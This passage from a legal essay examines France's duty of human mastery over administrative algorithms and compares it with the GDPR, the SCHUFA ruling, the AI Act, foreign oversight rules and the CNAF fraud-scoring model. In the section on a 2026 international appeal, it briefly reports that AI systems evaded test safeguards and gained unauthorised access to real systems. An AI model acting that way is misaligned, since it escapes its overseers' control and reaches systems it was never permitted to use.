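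Liability helps only after harm occurs, and a claimant must usually prove fault. Testard notes that courts often impose duties of means (reasonable efforts) and take difficulty into account, so they may expect less because digital tools are technical and keep changing. In 2021 he found very few concrete cases. He also expects outsourcing to blur who is responsible. An agency that cannot explain its supplier's model would struggle to say whether the supplier or its own settings caused the damage.

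The old duties therefore cover much of what human mastery requires, but they apply to the decision and its consequences and do not oblige anyone to understand the system before it starts making decisions.

### A right to a human decision

The best argument for reading mastery as a right to a human decision comes from the theory of the administrative act. Hammoudi's 2022 article *Enjeux juridiques des algorithmes publics en droit administratif français* identifies will and interpretation as two pillars of administrative law. An algorithm can calculate and reason, but it has no will and does not interpret, so if a decision requires both, it seems to require a person. Hammoudi sees a paradox here, because French administrative law prizes objectivity and neutrality, yet the machine that seems to achieve both perfectly is less capable as a lawyer.

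Hammoudi criticises the law for treating human will as either present or absent, depending on whether a decision rests "solely" on an algorithm. A tax calculation is fully automatic, yet people settled every step beforehand. She contrasts it with an imaginary prison that orders a full search of a prisoner's clothing, relying on a system that has learned to detect suspicious behaviour. An official makes that decision, but an official who understands the technology only superficially may contribute less human will than the programmers of the tax scale did.

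She also reports a finer classification by Jean-Baptiste Duclercq, who distinguishes processes without human validation, those in which a person can only accept or reject the result, and those in which the algorithm is only one factor a person considers. The middle category covers many of the cases that advisers worry about. But the classification is based only on the person's freedom at the end of the process, so the tax scale would still rank as the least human of the three.

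Guglielmi is more attached to the human decision as an ideal. He writes that algorithms damage an ethical conception in which a decision results from free will applied to a unique situation. Yet, following the human rights commission, he presents the right to human intervention as one of the guarantees that the law *should* affirm, not as something the duty of mastery already provides. The nearest judicial protection he describes is a June 2022 ruling on online applications for residence permits. The Conseil d'État required the government to help people who struggle with the online service, and to guarantee another route when its design prevents an application. The ruling protects access to the administration but does not settle who or what then decides.

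This reading does not fit current law, because Article 47 makes mastery one of the conditions under which an administration may decide without a person. Italian and Spanish lawyers discuss a domain reserved for humans, but the French authors considered here do not derive one from "maîtrise".

Ducros and colleagues treat human mastery as a guarantee of explanation. They divide the law on algorithms into rules on when an administration may automate, rules on how the calculation must work, and rules on what people may learn about it. They place the duty of mastery among the rules on information, within a right that is growing into a more ambitious "right to explanation". Guglielmi classifies the duty in almost the same way. This classification fits the statute's stated purpose, but it leaves out the controller's duty to master changes to the processing.

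### A phrase that reassures the public

Guglielmi words the sceptical view most harshly, although he is writing about administrative procedure in general. He argues that since the 1990s, French administration has increasingly valued procedure as a "parapluie sécuritaire" (protective umbrella) and a "satisfaction lénifiante" (soothing satisfaction) for users, with the substance of the law coming second. A duty to master one's algorithms, which no judge has yet defined and each agency assesses for itself, could easily serve the same purposes. Testard adds a political motive, which is that an algorithm can hide choices officials would rather not defend. Confidence in the objectivity of a controlled machine makes those choices easier to hide. He thinks liability law can prevent this.

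In 2023, Ducros and colleagues formally requested information about fourteen public and private algorithms, ranging from a metro turnstile to the tool that estimates the risk of tax fraud. They received six substantive replies. Only one was positive, from Pôle emploi, the public employment service, which sent the source code of a program that prioritises jobseekers' emails. The group then collected 163 judgments from June 2022 to the end of August 2024 that involved Article L. 311-3-1, the rule on notices and disclosure. Over the same period, it found only two relevant judgments on access to source code.

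They also tried to study the opinions of the CADA, the commission that people must consult before suing for access to administrative documents. The CADA could not release a complete set because it had neither adequate software nor enough staff to anonymise them. In January 2024 it gave itself a year to release the older ones, but missed the deadline.

These results concern disclosure and are only limited evidence about mastery, since an agency that ignores a request may still understand its program well. Fourteen requests is also a small sample, and some went to private bodies that Article 47's mastery sentence does not cover. But the study's underlying point, that people cannot contest an algorithm's use or its calculations if they do not know that it was involved or how it worked, also applies to mastery.

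The 1978 act's right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing is a precedent for a French guarantee losing its force. Ducros and colleagues cite work by their co-author Noé Wagener on how that right was nearly abandoned around 1990, and say the CNIL played a major part.

The duty of mastery has more than "little legal effect". The Conseil constitutionnel relied on it in 2018 to bar self-revising algorithms from being the sole basis for a decision, and that limit applies even if nobody sues. Weak enforcement makes the rule less useful, but not meaningless. Scholars who document the failures want the rules to work, and none of them argues that the sentence requiring mastery has no content.

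### Whether "maîtrise" is a legal concept

One would expect a legal concept to have a reasonably stable definition, produce legal consequences of its own, and guide judges in deciding cases. French administrative lawyers also have a looser standard. Around 1950 Georges Vedel, writing about grossly unlawful acts by the administration, distinguished conceptual notions from functional ones. Lawyers can define a conceptual notion completely by its content, whereas a functional notion is unified only by the purpose it serves and stays open to unforeseen cases.

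French legal scholars have not settled on a stable definition of "maîtrise". Guglielmi uses the word in two ways within one article. He quotes the statute, and he also treats knowledge and mastery of data and processes as part of a democratic question about who holds the power to process data, who checks that power and who answers to citizens. Hammoudi goes through the conditions that Article 47 sets for automated administrative decisions without mentioning the sentence on mastery. The meaning has become less settled now that the AI Act's French version uses the same word for staff training.

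Accounts of the duty's scope also vary. Guglielmi, like Ducros and colleagues, describes it as applying to individual decisions based on an algorithm, omitting the word "solely". Taken literally, this would extend the duty to decision aids, where Article 47 does not impose it. Neither text argues for the extension, so the omission is probably shorthand, which is common when a term has no fixed content.

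The legal consequences are easier to find, although scholars do not always attribute them to mastery. Hammoudi treats the 2018 limit on self-revising algorithms as an idea found in the ruling but not in the statute. If she is right, the court created a rule and the word "maîtrise" contributed little. The court itself, however, derived the limit from the controller's duty.

The scholars report little use of the concept by judges outside the constitutional court. Ducros and colleagues cite a 2021 comparative study by Lucie Cluzel-Métayer whose title calls judicial control of algorithmic decisions "embryonnaire" (embryonic). Administrative judges, according to Guglielmi, do not examine the algorithm directly, so they have had little occasion to ask who masters it.

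"Maîtrise" does not yet meet the strict criteria for an established legal concept and is closer to one of Vedel's functional notions. Its purpose is to ensure that someone in the administration can answer for an automated decision, and the courts can decide what that requires as new systems appear.

How durable such a notion seems depends partly on how one tells its history. Hammoudi describes a regime that Parliament built up in stages in 1978, 2004, 2016 and 2018, while Wagener describes the loss, over part of the same period, of the abandoned right to contest automated reasoning. These accounts are compatible because the texts accumulated while at least one of the rights in them fell out of use. Even if the notion lasts, the regime has gaps. Hammoudi points out that it is built around personal data and individual decisions, so it would not cover a program that closes a flooded road or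 orders a preventive cull of poultry without using personal data. Nobody would therefore owe a duty of mastery under Article 47 for either program.

### Generative AI and systems nobody can explain

Guglielmi applies his theory of will expressed in advance even to self-learning algorithms whose reasoning nobody can really trace. The decision exists, its legality is not threatened in principle, and the administration must bear the consequences if it turns out to be wrong. The duty of mastery is stricter. Under Article 47 and the 2018 ruling, an administration that cannot explain how the system handled a person's file may not let that system decide alone. The old law of competence has no such requirement, so this is the clearest case in which the 2018 ruling's sentence on mastery adds something to the classical duties.

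French legal scholars have still written little on generative AI and the duty of mastery, and research in 2025 on automated decisions concentrated on litigation and access to information. Hammoudi's argument predates the spread of chatbots and needs some adjustment. A language model can produce a plausible interpretation of a regulation, so it is harder to argue that software never interprets. Her point about will is less affected, because the model's interpretation has no legal force until an authority adopts it.

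A regional official might ask a language model to draft a letter refusing an apprentice's application, and the draft might cite a missing payslip that is actually in the file. If she signs it, a court can annul the decision for an error of fact, regardless of who wrote the draft. The classical duties are enough here, and Article 47 does not require the region to master the model. If the region lets the model decide and send the letter alone, the duty to master it applies. The model could write the apprentice a fluent explanation, but that would also be generated text, with no guarantee that it describes how the model reached the refusal.

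The 2025 report *Le service public à l'épreuve de l'intelligence artificielle*, coordinated by Émilie Agnoux and Johan Theuret, comes more from people in public administration and policy than from legal scholars. Agnoux and Theuret use the phrase "maîtrise publique" (public mastery) for something wider than Article 47 covers. They fear that the State will depend on suppliers and lose its own expertise, and they want administrations to identify and protect the human skills that automation threatens. Their concern is closer to the 2016 rule on mastery of information systems than to an applicant's right to an explanation.

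Agnoux and Theuret also propose that a competent person validate every individual decision based on an algorithm before it takes effect, especially in health, justice and benefits. They present this as going further than the existing rights to information and transparency, which implies that current law does not require it. The proposal would guarantee everyone a human decision, which "maîtrise" does not. But if it applied to thousands of simple refusals based on income, officials could end up signing them en masse, a practice the Conseil d'État has called a screen. Agnoux and Theuret warn against treating officials merely as supervisors of machines, and a duty to approve each result could push officials into that role unless they had the time and knowledge to refuse.

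## Human review and oversight rules outside French law

Agnoux and Theuret propose that a competent person validate every individual decision. This would put a "human in the loop", meaning here a person who must act before each decision takes effect. A system with a "human on the loop" runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons used these terms to distinguish a weapon that strikes only on a person's command from one that picks its own targets under an operator who can override it.

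For the regional grant, a human in the loop would read each apprentice's file before the letter went out. A human on the loop might watch the daily totals and stop the program if refusals jumped from 20 to 60 per cent. That person would catch a coding error that affected everyone but would be unlikely to notice a mistake in one apprentice's file.

The European Commission's expert group on AI added the term "human in command" in its 2019 ethics guidelines. A human in command oversees a system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decides when, how and whether to use it. This is the closest English expression to maîtrise humaine, although it includes no duty to explain a result. The AI Act does not use the term.

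### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 47 of the French act relies on the exception for national law.

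The regulation is more lenient than French law on sensitive data. *(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA* (De Cooman and Dejaer, 2024) explains that a fully automated decision may use data on health or religion if there are suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves an important public interest. France's Article 47 bars fully automated administrative decisions from using such data.

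De Cooman and Dejaer describe four long-running disputes about Article 22 of the GDPR. Lawyers disagreed over whether it creates a right that people must invoke or a ban that binds the controller from the start. They also disagreed over what counts as the "decision" when several bodies process a case in stages, how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article, and whether the regulation gives a right to an explanation.

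The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused OQ a loan based on the probability of repayment that SCHUFA had calculated. OQ asked SCHUFA which data it had used and asked it to erase any that were wrong. SCHUFA sent him his score and a general account of its method, but withheld the data and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the Land of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ sued in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision.

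The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a case note, reproduces this part of the ruling. The court feared a gap in protection if the score were only a preparatory act, because the bank cannot explain a calculation it did not make and SCHUFA would owe no explanation, having decided nothing. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's warning of "a risk of circumventing Article 22". The court also relied on the fact that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". On the older dispute over whether a person must invoke Article 22, it treated the article as a ban that applies whether or not anyone does.

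### What happens to a "mere aid"

SCHUFA makes it harder for an administration to call a score a decision aid just because an official signs the letter, since how officials use the score now matters more than its label. The regional official who follows the program in nineteen cases out of twenty is in a similar position to the bank in SCHUFA. The town hall's housing official, who reads every file and departs from the ranking about one time in ten, has a better defence, but the court gave no percentage, so it is unclear exactly where a strong influence begins.

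The translations are also open to argument. In French, the Wiesbaden court's question concerned a bank that bases its decision on the score "de manière déterminante" (decisively). De Cooman and Dejaer summarise the ruling more narrowly, as covering a bank that relies "(quasi) exclusivement" ((almost) exclusively) on the score. An official who weighs three other documents but treats a low score as decisive probably draws strongly on the score under the court's wording, but does not rely on it almost exclusively, as the narrower summary requires.

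The ruling also involved three parties, namely the agency that calculated the score, the bank that used it and the customer. When a French region builds and uses its own score, there is no separate agency, and the dispute is about whether the region's officials really take part in the decision. According to an analysis of SCHUFA published by Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, human intervention must involve real reflection and deliberation, and a decision remains automated if the intervention is only a pretence. The European data protection authorities had taken the same position in their 2018 guidelines, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal applied this approach to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after software flagged them for fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown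 that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

Guglielmi treats a program's output as a preparatory step when it only helps an official, and in French administrative law such steps are not normally decisions open to challenge. In SCHUFA, the CJEU did not treat that classification as decisive under Article 22. A score could therefore be a decision in EU law but a preparatory step in French law. The European ban would cover it, but Article 47's exception, which applies only to individual administrative decisions, might not. A region could argue that the score and the refusal form one decision, but it would then owe the duty of mastery for the score.

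The court also said that a national law authorising automated decisions must include safeguards, at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision. Article 47 provides these through the administrative appeal, which no agency may decide solely by machine. But under the general French rule, an appeal counts as rejected if the agency does not reply within two months. An apprentice whose appeal is rejected this way has been refused twice with no sign that anyone opened her file, and she could argue that French law has not given her the human intervention the GDPR requires.

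The CJEU later ruled on explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the court required the controller to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her data it used. Sending her a formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The apprentice with 58 points might learn, for example, that a rent 50 euros higher would have taken her to 60. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

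This brings EU law close to the purpose of the French duty. The words "actually applied" also support a strict reading of Article 47, under which a region could not give the apprentice only a plausible approximation of what its neural network did. EU law still starts from the person's request, whereas the French sentence requires the controller to keep up with changes to the processing before anybody asks.

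### Who oversees a system under the AI Act

The AI Act covers many of the decision-support systems that Article 22 leaves out, because it classifies systems mainly by their use, whether or not a person signs the decision. Its high-risk uses include software that helps public authorities assess entitlement to essential benefits and software that determines admission to schools and universities. A system that performs only a preparatory task can be exempt, unless it profiles people. The region's scoring model, which evaluates each apprentice's economic situation, would therefore be high-risk if the grant counts as essential assistance.

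Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer, which uses the system, to apply. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. An agency that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

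The provider must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

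Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a person to take part in the decision only for remote biometric identification, which uses features such as faces to recognise people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. For other systems, the overseer may be "on the loop", monitoring the system without approving each decision. For example, an agency could let its benefits model run while a trained team monitored it, provided that Article 22 of the GDPR and national law allowed the automation.

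Lawyers can still argue about how much freedom the ordinary official must have. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, which supports the Conseil d'État's view that each administration decides how far its officials may depart from a recommendation. But the people an administration names as overseers must have "authority". An agency could let only a few supervisors override the recommendation and instruct everyone else to follow it, but it would breach the article if it gave nobody that power.

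De Cooman and Dejaer point out that, under the GDPR and the AI Act together, better human oversight could leave the person affected by a decision knowing less about the calculation behind it. If a competent person examines each case before the decision, as the AI Act may lead agencies to arrange, the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. The person affected then loses the GDPR's right to information about the system's logic. She keeps the right, under Article 86 of the AI Act, to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

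This argument holds only if a person reviews each decision before it takes effect, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not generally require. If the overseer only monitors the system, Article 22 of the GDPR still applies. Even if Article 22 did not apply, French claimants would lose less, because Article L. 311-3-1 of the Code des relations entre le public et l'administration entitles them to obtain the algorithm's rules even when an official makes the decision.

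No agency has to follow these articles yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The French duty of mastery, by contrast, has been in force since 2018.

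### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe can join. Its *Manuel sur les droits humains et l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), a handbook for officials, calls the convention the first international treaty on AI and human rights. The convention's obligations cover a system's whole life cycle. The handbook describes this cycle as running from planning and data collection through testing and operation to withdrawal, with activities that often overlap and may start again after a substantial change. French law has a related requirement of mastery of the processing's "évolutions".

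The convention obliges each party to have adequate transparency and oversight requirements suited to the context and the risk, but lets the party choose them. It does not require a person to take part in each decision. Its article on remedies is more specific and requires that people receive enough information to contest decisions that a system made or "substantially informed" and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. This wording covers decision aids whether or not the official played a real part in the decision. By comparison, a claimant under Article 47 of the French act contests the decision she received, and the act gives her no separate action against the program.

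The convention and the AI Act also cover a narrower range of software than French law. According to the handbook, AI systems as the convention defines them differ from simpler software that automatically executes rules set only by people. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. The program that compares an applicant's income with a 1,000-euro ceiling is therefore not AI under either text. Article 47 still applies to it, because the French duty covers automated processing of personal data, whatever the technique.

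### When national law requires a person

In Germany, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. The income ceiling would meet these conditions once a provision allowed automation. The region's trained score would not, unless the region first turned it into a binding scale that left officials no room for judgment. The section resembles the restriction the Sénat wanted in 2018, and is just as easy for a court to apply.

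Section 24 of the German act also requires an authority that uses automatic equipment to take account of relevant facts that a person reports and the automated procedure would miss. Tax returns have a free-text field, and an entry there sends the file to an official. An applicant whose declared income included a one-off reimbursement of 200 euros could mention it there and reach an official before the refusal, whereas in France she would have to wait for the refusal and appeal.

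In Canada, the required human involvement depends on how serious a decision's consequences are. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which has bound most federal departments since 2019, covers systems that make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a person, so it also applies to decision aids. Before launch, the department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels. Level I is for brief and often reversible effects, and Level IV for irreversible and perpetual ones. A system may decide alone at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, a person must intervene during the process and make the final decision. A decision on an 800-euro grant would probably be at Level I or II, while a decision to remove someone from the country would be at Level III or IV.

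The Canadian department must also test the data and the system for unfair bias, monitor the results, have experts review the system when the impact is high enough, train its staff, and give people an explanation and a means of recourse. Much of this is mastery in the French sense, but the directive gives more detail about how to achieve it. The directive is an internal policy, however, and the Treasury Board enforces it mainly through administrative measures against departments. In court, a claimant would normally have to rely on general administrative law.

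Italian judges have gone furthest in requiring a person in each decision. The cases arose from a school staffing reform in which a ministry algorithm sent teachers to distant provinces although posts were free in the provinces they preferred. In a series of rulings in December 2019, beginning with no. 8472, the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, laid down three principles. The algorithm must be knowable and comprehensible, it must not discriminate, and it must not be the exclusive basis of the decision. The process must therefore include a human contribution able to "controllare, validare ovvero smentire" (check, validate or refute) the automatic decision, an arrangement the court called, in English, "human in the loop".

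Two of those verbs match the "contrôle" and "validation" that the Conseil constitutionnel required of data controllers in 2018. In France they apply to changes in the rules, whereas the Italian official checks and validates the result in a particular case. The frozen points scale, approved every January, would satisfy the French court even if no official saw the apprentice's file. In Italy, someone would also have to be able to reject her 58 points before the region refused her.

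The Italian legislature has since adopted the judges' approach. The 2023 public contracts code repeats the three principles almost word for word. Law no. 132 of 2025 limits AI in public administration to a supporting role and makes the person who decides solely responsible for the result. Neither text explains how an official with hundreds of files would find time to refute an automated result, the difficulty the Défenseur des droits found in the Parcoursup committees.

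The United Kingdom has moved in the opposite direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles. The general restriction on significant automated decisions now covers only those that use special categories of data, such as health data. Organisations may automate other significant decisions if they have a lawful basis, tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may specify by regulation what that phrase covers. Human review in the UK therefore mostly comes after the decision, as it does under Article 47, but British law has no equivalent of the duty of mastery that accompanies it in France.

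In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office sent to federal agencies in April 2025, sets rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it, so agencies cannot avoid the rules just by adding human sign-off. They must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. Chief AI officers can waive these practices for a particular use, and the memorandum creates no right that a citizen can enforce in court.

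### The French duty beside the others

| Rule | Trigger | Object of control | Moment | Skills required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article 47 | Individual administrative decision by an algorithm alone | The processing and its changes | Throughout use, and when explaining a result | None listed, but the controller must be able to explain | Administrative appeal with a human part; annulment; CNIL measures |
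| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decision based solely on automated processing, including some scores | The individual decision | Before the decision, or on request under an exception | Authority and competence to change the result, under the guidelines | Human intervention; complaint; court action |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI system, including decision aids | The system in use and its outputs | At design and throughout use | Competence, training, authority, awareness of automation bias | Explanation under Article 86; complaint to the supervisory authority |
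| Council of Europe convention | AI system that can affect human rights | Activities throughout the life cycle | From planning to withdrawal | Left to each party | Means to contest the decision and, where appropriate, the use of the system |
| Germany, sections 24 and 35a | Fully automated administrative act | The kind of decision, and facts the program missed | When legislating, and before the decision | None listed | Ordinary objection and court action |
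| Italy, case law since 2019 | Administrative decision that uses an algorithm | The individual result | Before the decision takes effect | Ability to check, validate or refute | Annulment |
| Canada, federal directive | System that makes or supports a decision | The system; also the final decision at Levels III and IV | Before launch, during use and at the decision | Training that increases with the impact level | Recourse within the department; judicial review |
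| United Kingdom, 2025 act | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The individual decision | Mostly after the decision | Involvement must be meaningful | Comment, human intervention and contestation |
| United States, M-25-21 | AI output as a principal basis for a high-impact decision | The system and its effects | Before and during use | Training for operators | Human review and appeal, where appropriate |

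These rules may suggest that France regulates the authority's control over its system, while other countries regulate a person's role in the decision. Article 22, the Italian rulings and the British act fit that description well. None of them requires the institution to understand its software as an end in itself. An Italian official can refute a result because the case file contradicts it, even if nobody in the ministry could rewrite the code.

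Canada and the EU AI Act both require tests and continuous monitoring. Older European laws also provide for supervision of automated systems. Article 41 of Spain's 2015 act on the legal regime of the public sector requires the administration to name, before it automates an action, the body responsible for specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision, quality control and, where appropriate, an audit of the source code. Section 88 of the German tax code, which covers the software that selects tax returns for checking, requires officials to examine a sufficient random sample of cases, to be able to select any case for checking themselves, and to review regularly whether the software achieves its purpose. Random sampling is a good safeguard against a model that never flags a certain kind of error, but Article 47 of the French Data Protection Act does not expressly require it.

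The CJEU has also adopted a limit much like the French one on self-revising algorithms. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it interpreted an EU directive that lets authorities screen air passengers' booking data against "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this wording excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It also relied on the directive's requirement that a person examine each match individually. The judgment therefore regulates both the system and the person's role in the decision, in a field where mistakes can lead to arrest.

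The comparison also oversimplifies French law, because most of its rules, including Article 47's own ban on decisions made by machine alone, regulate a person's role in the decision.

Article 47 is still unusual in how it combines these elements. Under this statute, which covers simple programs as well as AI, a public body may make a decision without human involvement only if it itself understands the processing, including later changes. Canada's requirements are more precise, but they are an internal policy. Spain's act names a responsible body but does not require it to be able to explain a result to the person concerned. The AI Act places most of the design work on the provider, which is often a company, while Article 47 holds the administration to its duty even when it buys the software.

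### The September 2026 call and France's own initiative

International declarations on advanced AI use similar language to address a different problem. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to recent cases in which AI systems evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and calls for AI to remain "under human direction, oversight and control". The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

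Twenty countries signed, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia. France, the United Kingdom, the United States and China did not. Press reports counted more than twenty countries, but the 22 names on the published list include two from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives a total of 20.

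France gave no official reason at the time for not signing. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported two days later that the minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, had not reacted, and cautioned that not signing does not mean opposing the principle. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) speculated that France might have wanted to initiate its own text, which is consistent with later events.

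On 23 September, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on the risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Le Hénanff also sought a G7 group to test advanced models and share information on incidents. She told the French Senate that the United States would not join a common statement and that France would return to the subject in December, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico Europe.

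France then hosted its own declaration on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September appeal among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for it, so France probably had no objection of principle to the appeal. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six states signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All but France had signed the September appeal. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. The companies set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak.

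The vocabulary shows how far the two declarations are from Article 47. Announcing the Paris Call, President Macron wrote of "la maîtrise de ses risques" (mastery of its risks), using the word in its everyday sense of keeping a danger within bounds. The Finnish title of the September appeal uses *hallinta*, which, like maîtrise, can mean both control of a thing and command of a language. Both declarations concern control of general-purpose models, mainly by developers, evaluators and governments. Neither covers a benefits agency that runs a simple scoring program, and a claimant cannot rely on either when she asks why the agency refused her.

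## What deployed French systems show

The duty of mastery has bound public bodies since 2018, but few have published enough about a system for outsiders to judge whether staff understand it and can correct it. The main exception is the CNAF's scoring of benefit recipients. Associations obtained old versions of the code, the fund has released the current one, its ethics committee publishes minutes, and both sides in a lawsuit have argued over figures.

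Documents of this kind are good evidence that an agency knows its rules and has changed them, but they don't reliably show what an official would have done with a particular file if the score hadn't flagged it. Showing that would require a record of the files she set aside and why, or a comparison with officials who work without the score.

### How the CNAF builds the score

The 101 local family benefit funds (caisses d'allocations familiales, or CAFs) serve 13.8 million households and paid out more than 108.6 billion euros in 2024. Many benefits depend on people's declarations about their income, family and housing, under rules that are often complicated. The funds use a statistical tool called DMDE, short for "datamining données entrantes" (data mining of incoming data), to find files that probably contain an overpayment of more than 600 euros over six months. CNAF's press kit *Transparence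 et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains how the tool works.

The tool looks for overpayments, whether they result from an honest mistake or a lie. Members of the ethics committee asked why it ignores underpayments, since an error can also cost the household money. CNAF replied that households or CAFs eventually correct 90 per cent of underpayments but only 40 per cent of overpayments, according to its minutes of the 6 October meeting, *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025). A check may still reveal that the CAF owes the household money, but CNAF did not design the score to find such cases.

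The CNAF scores files with logistic regression, an old and fairly transparent statistical technique. Its statisticians use past files to estimate a coefficient for each characteristic, or variable, that measures how strongly it is associated with a large overpayment. For a new file, the program adds up the coefficients that apply, plus a constant, and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Anyone with the coefficients and the household's data can redo the calculation.

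Coefficients are easier to read as odds ratios, which show how much each characteristic multiplies the odds of an overpayment. *Mémoire en réplique*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's pleading for the associations suing the fund, cites several from the 2014 version of the tool. The ratio was 1.85 for a recent separation, divorce or bereavement and 1.55 for a child over 19 in the household. If a household starts at a score of 0.50, or even odds, a separation raises its odds to 1.85 to 1 and its score to about 0.65. If a child then turns 20, the odds rise to about 2.87 to 1 and the score to 0.74.

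Lucie Gonzalez, the CNAF's director of statistics, says in the press kit that the fund kept this method because people can read and explain it. The fund can state how much each item added to a particular score, so it is much better able to explain its results than the region with the frozen neural network.

CNAF's command of the system has limits, however. An ethics working group asked what would happen if the tool looked for overpayments of at least 1,000 euros instead of 600. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025) records that the fund could not say without building a new model, which it considered a disproportionate amount of work. It kept the 600-euro threshold it had used in 2018, although inflation has since lowered its real value.

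### Two models since January 2026

The fund built its previous model, the 2018 model, on data from 2015 to 2017 and used it until the end of 2025. Parliament and the government changed the benefit rules in the meantime, notably with a 2019 reform of the *prime d'activité*, a supplement for people on low wages. The model's training data predated this reform. The duty of mastery covers "évolutions" of the processing, and this case suggests a weakness in that wording, because a program can stay the same while the law and the population change.

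The new model, which internal documents call the 2025 model and the press kit calls DMDE 2026, responds to another reform. Since March 2025 the CAFs have prefilled people's quarterly income declarations with data from employers and other bodies. Checks normally look back two years, so until March 2027 they will cover months from before and after this change. The fund therefore runs two models, with 17 variables for the earlier months and 11 for the later ones. *Mémoire en observations* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, 2026), a later pleading, describes four programs. One calculates the first score, another looks for corrections that the household has made to its prefilled income, a third calculates the second score, and the last combines the two scores.

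The program weights each score by the time it covers. Suppose a household scores 0.90 on the first model and 0.60 on the second. At the end of June 2026, the two-year period contains eight months from before the reform and sixteen from after it, so the combined score is 0.70 if the program counts whole months. By March 2027 it will have fallen to 0.60, even if the household's circumstances have not changed. The score changes every month, but the fund set the formula in advance, so this is not the kind of self-revising algorithm that the Conseil constitutionnel excluded in 2018.

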